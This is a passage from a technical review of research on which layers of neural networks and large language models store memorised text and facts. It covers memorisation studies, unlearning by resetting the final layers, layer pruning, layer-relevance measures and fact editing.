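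Two papers from 2025 suggest that recited text is stored near the top of the network, whereas the results above seem to place it near the bottom. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, switched off attention in one block at a time and found that the model recited less. Its performance on reasoning tests fell least when the block was near the output. Switching off upper attention could therefore reduce recitation with little harm to other abilities.

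Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, suggest that the two groups studied different kinds of passage. Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to classify recited passages from the attention patterns of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Some passages are largely predictable from the prompt because they repeat or follow a template. The most informative patterns for these "guessed" passages were in the lower layers. For passages that the model had to recall, the most informative patterns were in the highest layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. They also found that 54% of the passages in the study by Stoehr and colleagues were computer code, which has a very regular structure.

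This can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues left out code and repetitive passages and still found that memorisation peaked in the lower layers. They looked at which weights training had changed to fit a passage, while Dentan and colleagues looked at where attention was distinctive during recitation. The lower layers could hold much of what identifies a passage, and the upper layers could turn it into the exact words.

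### Reciting is a fragile measure of storage

Experimenters usually count a passage as recited only if the model reproduces 32 or 50 tokens of it exactly. Suppose a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent. It will complete about 95% of 50-token passages perfectly. If a small disturbance lowers its per-token accuracy to 98%, it will complete only about 36%. The model would still get nearly every token right, but an experimenter who counted exact matches would conclude that it had lost most of the passages.

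Real models are sensitive in this way. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10 to 20% of the recitations that earlier researchers had recorded for the same Pythia models. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and Eichin and colleagues think tiny numerical differences between computers were the likely cause. If rounding errors can stop a recitation, switching off attention in an upper block can also stop one without removing the stored text.

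Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, give a further reason to distinguish storing a passage from reciting it. They continued training Pythia models on the usual data with new passages inserted, and trained matching models without the passages. During recitation, they replaced the internal state at one position in the prompt with a state from unrelated text and checked whether the next token changed. Only some of the memorised tokens depended on the prompt. The model filled in the others using its ordinary knowledge of language. A passage therefore doesn't need to be stored in the weights as a complete string, and a layer can be necessary for recitation because it supplies general language skills.

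The same caution applies to the lower layers. Removing one attention head stopped the model from reciting many different passages, so that head is more likely to perform a step they all depend on, such as picking out rare words in the prompt, than to store them all. The evidence from training updates is better support for lower-layer storage because it doesn't rely on breaking the recitation.

A stronger test would adapt the method of Maini and colleagues. A researcher could reset the upper layers of a language model, retrain only those layers on text that leaves out the memorised passages and anything close to them, and then check whether the model recites the passages again.

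### Can resetting the last layers make a model forget?

The answer has practical consequences, because people may ask a developer to delete their data from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without the data is the surest method but also the most expensive. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, proposed two cheaper methods, both of which freeze everything except the last k layers:

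- EU-k ("exact unlearning") resets the last k layers and trains them from scratch on the remaining data.
- CF-k ("catastrophic forgetting") keeps their trained weights and continues training them on the remaining data.

Goel and colleagues chose the last layers partly because they expected the early layers to hold generic features, and partly because those layers take the most computation to train. In their first test, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on five classes from CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget one class completely. The table shows how many pictures of that class the network still recognised.

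| Method | Deleted training pictures | New pictures of the class | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.0% | 97.3% | – |
| CF, last layer | 18.3% | 12.3% | 4.43 |
| EU, last layer | 9.6% | 4.3% | 9.38 |
| CF, last 10 layers | 15.6% | 9.3% | 5.22 |
| EU, last 10 layers | 2.0% | 0.0% | 10.78 |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.33 |

Resetting even one layer seems to work well here, but the test is easy to pass. The remaining data contain no examples of the deleted class, so nothing trains a new output layer to predict it, even if the layers below still represent it clearly.

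Goel and colleagues therefore designed a harder test. They swapped the labels of some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer ResNet on the result, and used each method to try to make the network forget the pictures with swapped labels. If the network still confused cats with dogs more often than one trained without those pictures, it had not fully forgotten them. When they reset only the last layer, much of the confusion remained, both on the deleted pictures and on new ones. The confusion decreased as they reset more layers, so the frozen layers had evidently kept part of what the network learned from the wrong labels.

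We would expect this from the results of Maini and colleagues, whose retraining test is the same procedure as EU-1 when applied to the final layer. In their networks, the wrong labels came back almost completely. The results from Dankers and Titov suggest that a language classifier would need a large k. Swapping the top six of 12 layers was enough on only a few tasks, and the right number would vary by task. Resetting the upper layers could make recited text seem to be gone when it isn't, since the exact words might stop appearing while the lower layers kept enough to help restore them.

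Researchers still use these methods, mostly as a comparison for new ones. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) resets the last five or ten layers, on the assumption that early layers mainly extract features. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) changes only the final layer, for convenience. This is the weakest form of EU-k, so it is not very informative when a new method outperforms it. Goel and colleagues describe EU-k and CF-k as simple tools for analysis and don't expect them to be a gold standard.

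Training the original network differently can make forgetting easier. When Goel and colleagues trained on pictures that combined patches from two photographs and stopped training early, resetting 10 layers removed almost as much of the confusion as resetting 50 layers of a normally trained network. The early stopping and mixed pictures had already reduced how much the network memorised.

Without such measures, a developer has to reset more layers to remove more of the deleted data's influence, which saves less time. In the 20-layer network, resetting and retraining the last ten layers took only about 13% less time than starting from scratch, and the frozen half of the network had still learned from the deleted data.

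## Do the upper layers of large language models carry knowledge?

For language models with billions of weights, most of the evidence comes from deleting layers rather than resetting them. Developers have a practical reason to study deletion because it makes a model smaller and faster. It also requires only the final trained weights. Deleting a layer avoids the misleading output of random weights, but it leaves the model with fewer steps to compute an answer.

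Deleting a layer can interfere with the storage, retrieval or output of a fact, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model has to store the link between the country and the city in its weights. While it processes the prompt, some layers have to retrieve that link by using those weights to add information about Paris to the residual stream. Later computation then has to turn the information into a high score for the token "Paris".

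### Deleting up to half of the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of neighbouring layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They reasoned that a block is safe to delete if it hardly changes the vector that passes through it. For a block of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they measured the angle between the vector that enters the block and the one that leaves it:

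d = (1/π) × arccos( (x_ℓ · x_ℓ₊ₙ) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_ℓ₊ₙ‖) )

Here x_ℓ is the vector entering layer ℓ at the last token of a text. The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular, so a block that turns the vector by 18 degrees has a distance of 0.1. The researchers averaged d over 10,000 web texts and, for each n, deleted the block with the smallest distance. That block was usually deep in the network but rarely included the last layer, which changed the vector a lot.

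They then briefly retrained the shortened models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing. They kept the remaining weights fixed and trained only small extra matrices in the feed-forward parts.

The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects. As more layers were deleted, accuracy stayed fairly close to its original level, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The table shows roughly where the drop occurred.

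| Models | Layers | Share deleted when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 32 | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen (7 and 14 billion) | 32 and 40 | 20% |

Results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about text passages, were similar. Healing improved MMLU scores only modestly, so relearning can't explain why the models still did well.

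Healing mattered much more under a simpler rule, deleting layers from the second-to-last downward without measuring any distances. Under this rule, Llama-2-70B quickly fell nearly to the level of guessing before healing, but after healing it did almost as well as when the block was chosen by distance. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the two ends of the network now meet and doesn't add knowledge. That is plausible, since a few hundred million tokens of general web text could hardly reteach a wide range of exam subjects through such small matrices.

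In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Gromov and colleagues give two possible explanations. Pretraining may not make good use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge. The MMLU results show that the remaining layers hold enough to pass this test. But the deleted layers may have held copies of the same content, or content that MMLU doesn't test, and the same is true of layers that can be reset without harm.

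MMLU tests whether a model can recognise the right answer among four, mostly in subjects that textbooks cover widely, so it is a weak test of rarer facts. The loss on ordinary web text was more sensitive to the deletions. In the healed models it rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, so the deletions did some harm even where MMLU accuracy was flat.

The loss also kept rising smoothly past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Gromov and colleagues describe the collapse as essential knowledge disappearing at a critical threshold. But if facts had disappeared a few at a time, accuracy should have declined gradually. The sudden fall to guessing may instead mean that the model lost a step every question requires, such as matching its answer to one of the four letters. In that case, the facts could still have been in the remaining layers.

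### Reasoning, mathematics and written answers

Since the loss rose with every deletion, Gromov and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy also fell. They considered whether deep layers might matter for reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. Deleting any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. On MMLU, accuracy stayed flat at first, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

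They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge. However, the written-reasoning test was not a very strong check on this claim, because even the intact model scored only about 43% on it, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

Later work found that the scoring method can change which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. When they scored the models by the probabilities given to the available answers, only deleting the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the models had to write their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

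The questions were the same, so a model missing a deep layer must often have given the right option the highest probability but failed to write it. In those cases the model still had access to enough knowledge to recognise the answer, and the deletion had probably damaged its output. But writing an answer without a list of options can require more complete knowledge, so the comparison doesn't rule out some loss of facts.

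Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers. That conclusion rests partly on HellaSwag and a key-value lookup task, neither of which tests knowledge of facts about the world. Another of their results fits it less well. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B science questions, including supporting evidence in the prompt reduced the damage from deleting layers, most of all for middle and deeper layers. If a supplied fact can partly make up for a missing layer, that layer may have helped the model recall facts. Alternatively, the evidence may have made the questions easy enough for a damaged model to answer.

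The strongest evidence that deleting layers destroys abilities comes from Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They deleted 25% of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the shortened models on answers written by the intact ones. One version of Llama-3.1-8B recovered 91.4% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but at best 63.4% on tasks that required writing solutions, code or summaries.

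They then gave the models a more favourable test by fine-tuning all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems:

| Model | Intact | After deletion | After fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

A damaged model has many chances to go wrong in a long solution, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested the models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% after the deletion and recovered to 51.1% after fine-tuning. So the models had become worse at arithmetic itself, as well as at writing long answers.

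Much longer retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Its accuracy on the sums was far below the original model's 58%, and after more fine-tuning it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. Minitron's developers report better results after several more stages of training, so the damage may not be permanent.

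These losses may have occurred because the shortened models had too few layers left to do the calculation, so they don't show that the deleted layers stored arithmetic. Resetting the layers instead of deleting them would help separate these explanations, because it keeps the number of layers the same. If a model with the same layers reset recovered fully after the same fine-tuning, having too few layers would be the more likely cause. If it recovered no better than the shortened model, the loss of stored content would be more likely, although the random layers might need longer training than the others.

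The layers that mattered for these skills also weren't always near the top. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Llama, arithmetic suffered most when the deleted layer was around the middle of the network. In Qwen, some early layers were expendable, while deleting layer 23 produced many more unmatched brackets in code. Deleting a layer harmed news summaries much less than mathematics or code, except where it damaged the model's text in general.

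### Does a layer matter less if it changes its input less?

Gromov and colleagues selected layers by similarity, so the damage they measured depends partly on whether similarity picks the right ones. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of measure with the effect of deleting each layer. It scores layers by one minus the cosine similarity of input and output, so a layer that barely changes its input scores close to zero.

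Scoring a layer by how much it changes the vector can be completely misleading. For any set of distinct labelled examples, there is provably a transformer that answers all of them correctly but gets every one wrong once its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer makes a tiny change to the vector, which later layers amplify until it determines the answer. The other layers get high scores by making large changes in directions that don't affect the output.

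Trained models showed a milder version of this problem. In OLMo, layer 16 had a very low score, yet deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. For the middle 28 layers, the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. It also gave the wrong exact rank in 93.8% of cases, compared with 96.4% for a random ordering of 28 layers.

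Hinostroza and colleagues propose a direct measure instead:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − guessing) / (accuracy of the intact model − guessing)

The formula treats any accuracy below the guessing rate as equal to that rate. If a model scores 80% intact and 50% without the layer, and guessing scores 25%, the layer's relevance is 1 − (50 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 0.55. A negative value means the model did better without the layer.

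By this measure, the same layer could matter for one task and not for another. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered its score by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but only about 1% on a programming dataset. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised its mathematics score by about 25% and lowered its programming score by about 6%.

Hinostroza and colleagues used the new measure to choose which layers to delete from Llama-3-8B, and could remove 22% of them while keeping accuracy on HellaSwag above 75%. The immediate drop that Gromov and colleagues saw on this test was therefore partly due to their choice of layers. But Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers using HellaSwag's training examples, so the shortened model may do badly on other tasks.

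### What the upper half seems to do

In the experiments by Lad and colleagues, described earlier, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one, and the last few layers were sensitive as well as the first. From this and other measurements, they propose that a language model processes text in four overlapping stages:

- The first layers combine tokens into words and names.
- The following layers build up features such as a word's meaning in context.
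- From about the middle, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
- The final layers suppress unlikely candidates and sharpen the prediction.

To track the last two stages, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output unit to the residual stream after each layer. The predictions were very uncertain through the first half of the network, then became steadily more definite. Feed-forward neurons that promote particular tokens became common from the middle onward and peaked at about 85% of the model's depth. Above that, neurons that suppress tokens were more common. If this account is right, facts enter the stream mostly in the middle of the network, and the top layers produce the output. But Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and much of their evidence shows what happens at each depth rather than what causes it.

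Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how far layers depend on one another. They skipped one layer of Llama-3.1-70B at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed:

change = ‖F_l − F̄_l‖ / ‖F_l‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers added to the residual stream a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. In another test, a layer was skipped only for the early part of a text, and the effect was measured on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

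Yet the layers in the second half mattered about as much as those in the first for the token the model was currently predicting. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers are important, but that they work mostly independently and refine the current prediction instead of producing results that later steps build on.

Refining a prediction can still require knowledge. If the lower half of a model narrows the answer to Seattle or Portland and an upper layer selects Seattle, the upper layer has contributed a fact, or at least the last part of one. The experiment shows that this contribution hardly affects later tokens, but it doesn't show whether the upper weights hold facts. It also used only ten mathematics problems, a poor test of factual recall.

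Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems used more layers. The layers that mattered were at about the same depth for easy and difficult mathematics problems, and for factual questions with few or many steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of an independently trained one with 1.5 billion. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, which would help explain why it can lose several of them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) used similar methods on the Qwen-2.5 family and also found that models under-used their depth, across model sizes, kinds of training and tasks, though some of its measures were unstable.

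One explanation is that the design of modern transformers weakens the upper layers during training. The residual stream grows with depth, so the output of a later layer changes its direction less. Csordás and colleagues add that a model could compensate with larger weights in the upper layers, but weight decay discourages this. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises a related argument, the "curse of depth", that deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged and so contribute little to training. This supports Gromov and colleagues' first explanation, that pretraining makes poor use of the deeper layers. That explanation doesn't require facts to be stored mainly in the lower layers.

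Which layers a model can do without may also depend on what it was trained to do. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) covers LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. Its most expendable layers were mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the network. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K performance if no two were consecutive, but 40% if consecutive layers could be skipped. Gromov and colleagues mention that an earlier study of BERT-type models, which also learn by filling in hidden words, found the lower layers more alike than the upper ones. The upper layers of models like Llama may therefore be expendable because those models are trained to predict the next token.

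### Replacing layers lost during training

The closest comparison to a reset at this scale comes from research on computer failures. Developers often split a large model across machines, each holding a group of consecutive layers called a stage. If every machine with a copy of a stage fails, that stage's weights are lost. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) investigates how to continue training without a saved copy.

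They trained a Llama-type model with 500 million weights and simulated failures, with a 16% chance that any given stage would be lost. They spared the stages that held the embeddings and the output unit. After each failure, they filled the missing stage with new weights and continued training the whole model. Fresh random weights gave the slowest progress. Copying the previous stage worked significantly better, and averaging the stages on either side worked better still. The best method was a weighted average:

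Wᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁) / (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁)

Wᵢ stands for the missing stage's weights. Each ω is the squared norm of a neighbouring stage's latest gradient, so the neighbour that is still changing more has more influence.

None of these replacements restores what was in the lost stage. The average probably works better because neighbouring layers do similar things, so their weights already produce output that the rest of the network can use. Random weights must be trained to do this from scratch. In reset experiments with retraining, comparing random weights with a neighbour's weights in the same way would help to show whether the damage comes from losing learned content or from losing a useful starting point for training.

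The result also differs from the finding for BERT, where resetting the top layers to random values improved fine-tuning on a new task. This experiment kept the same task and covered stages throughout the interior of the network.

Blagoev and colleagues could not replace the first and last stages in this way without a significant setback. They solved this by swapping the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half of the training batches. The second stage then partly learned the first stage's function, and the second-to-last partly learned the last stage's, so each could replace its neighbour after a failure. Here too, the training method determines whether a layer can be replaced.

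A layer can sometimes be replaced with the average of its neighbours without retraining. Wietrzykowski tried this on one layer at a time in the 30-layer model described earlier. Perplexity rose by only 2.6% for layer 19, but by more than 63,000% for layer 11. When he set the weights of nine supposedly redundant layers to zero together, the model failed completely. That result is hard to interpret because the nine included the first and last layers. Neither has a neighbour on both sides, and his noise test had already shown that the last layer was essential.

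### Where models retrieve facts and where researchers can edit them

Deletion shows which layers a model can do without, but other methods follow individual facts. One of them, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, "Seattle" has a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

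tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy name, restored activations) − P(Seattle | noisy name)

A large effect means that the restored activations carried information about the answer. Earlier researchers found the largest average effects in the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers and took this as a guide to where a fact is stored. They then developed ROME, which replaces a fact with a new one by changing one feed-forward matrix.

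Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where such an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and tried to overwrite each one at several layers. ROME achieved 99% of the maximum possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Tracing had placed many of the facts elsewhere. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

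ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Results varied more when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. An edit in one layer can then override information that other layers supply.

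A successful edit in an upper layer therefore shows only that new weights there can change the answer, not that the original fact was stored there. Tracing locates information in the activations while the model processes a prompt, but the weights that supplied this information may be in any earlier layer. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Resets test a third, which is whether the model still works without the trained weights in those layers.

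Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate a model's query for a fact from the fact it retrieves. They asked which continent a country is in and recorded the vector at the end of the question. For a pair such as Kenya and China, they took the difference between the two vectors and removed the part that distinguished Africa from Asia. They took the rest to indicate which country the question was about. Reversing that remainder in a question about Kenya should push the model toward retrieving China's continent.

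In Qwen-2.5-3B, while the continent information was still forming, this reversal changed both that information in later layers and the answer. Random changes of the same size served as a control for general disruption. In a separate test, each question included two countries. Changing a general signal for which country was wanted had less effect in later layers, but changing the continent information still had a large effect there. By those layers, the model appears to have retrieved the fact and to be working on its output. Damage to the upper layers could therefore prevent the right answer even if they stored none of the fact.

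But the division between the two phases wasn't clean. In Qwen, the signal for a particular pair of countries still had an effect in late layers. In Gemma, requests and content partly overlapped, and in Llama the researchers found no sustained range of layers where changing the request had an effect. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives another reason not to expect a fixed order. For questions that require several linked facts, the later facts were often easier to read from the last token than the earlier ones, even in shallow layers. The paper argues that models retrieve facts across the tokens of a prompt as well as from one layer to the next.

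Retrieved information is also easiest to read somewhat below the top. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, 2026) trained linear probes at many points in language and vision models. In the language models, probing a normalisation step about 60% of the way up achieved, on average, 86% of the possible improvement over probing the last layer. As with BERT, this shows where information is readable, but the weights that produce it may be lower down.

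These results suggest that next-token models retrieve many common facts before the upper layers, and that the upper layers do much of the processing needed to produce output. This is a weaker claim than that the upper layers store little knowledge. To test the stronger claim, researchers could adapt the retraining test suggested earlier for memorised passages by leaving rare facts, rather than those passages, out of the new text. They would need to score probabilities as well as written answers to avoid mistaking damaged output for forgotten facts.

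Editing experiments show why it is hard to tell whether upper layers store knowledge. *LSTMem* (2026) wrote new facts into the lower, middle or upper eight layers of Qwen3.5-2B, changing a similar number of weights each time. The model recalled the new facts best when they were in the upper layers, but those edits also interfered most with its existing knowledge. Editing the middle layers gave the best balance between recall and interference. The interference could mean that the edits overwrote facts stored in the upper layers. But those layers are close to the output, so an edit there could also change the answers to unrelated questions while leaving the stored facts intact.
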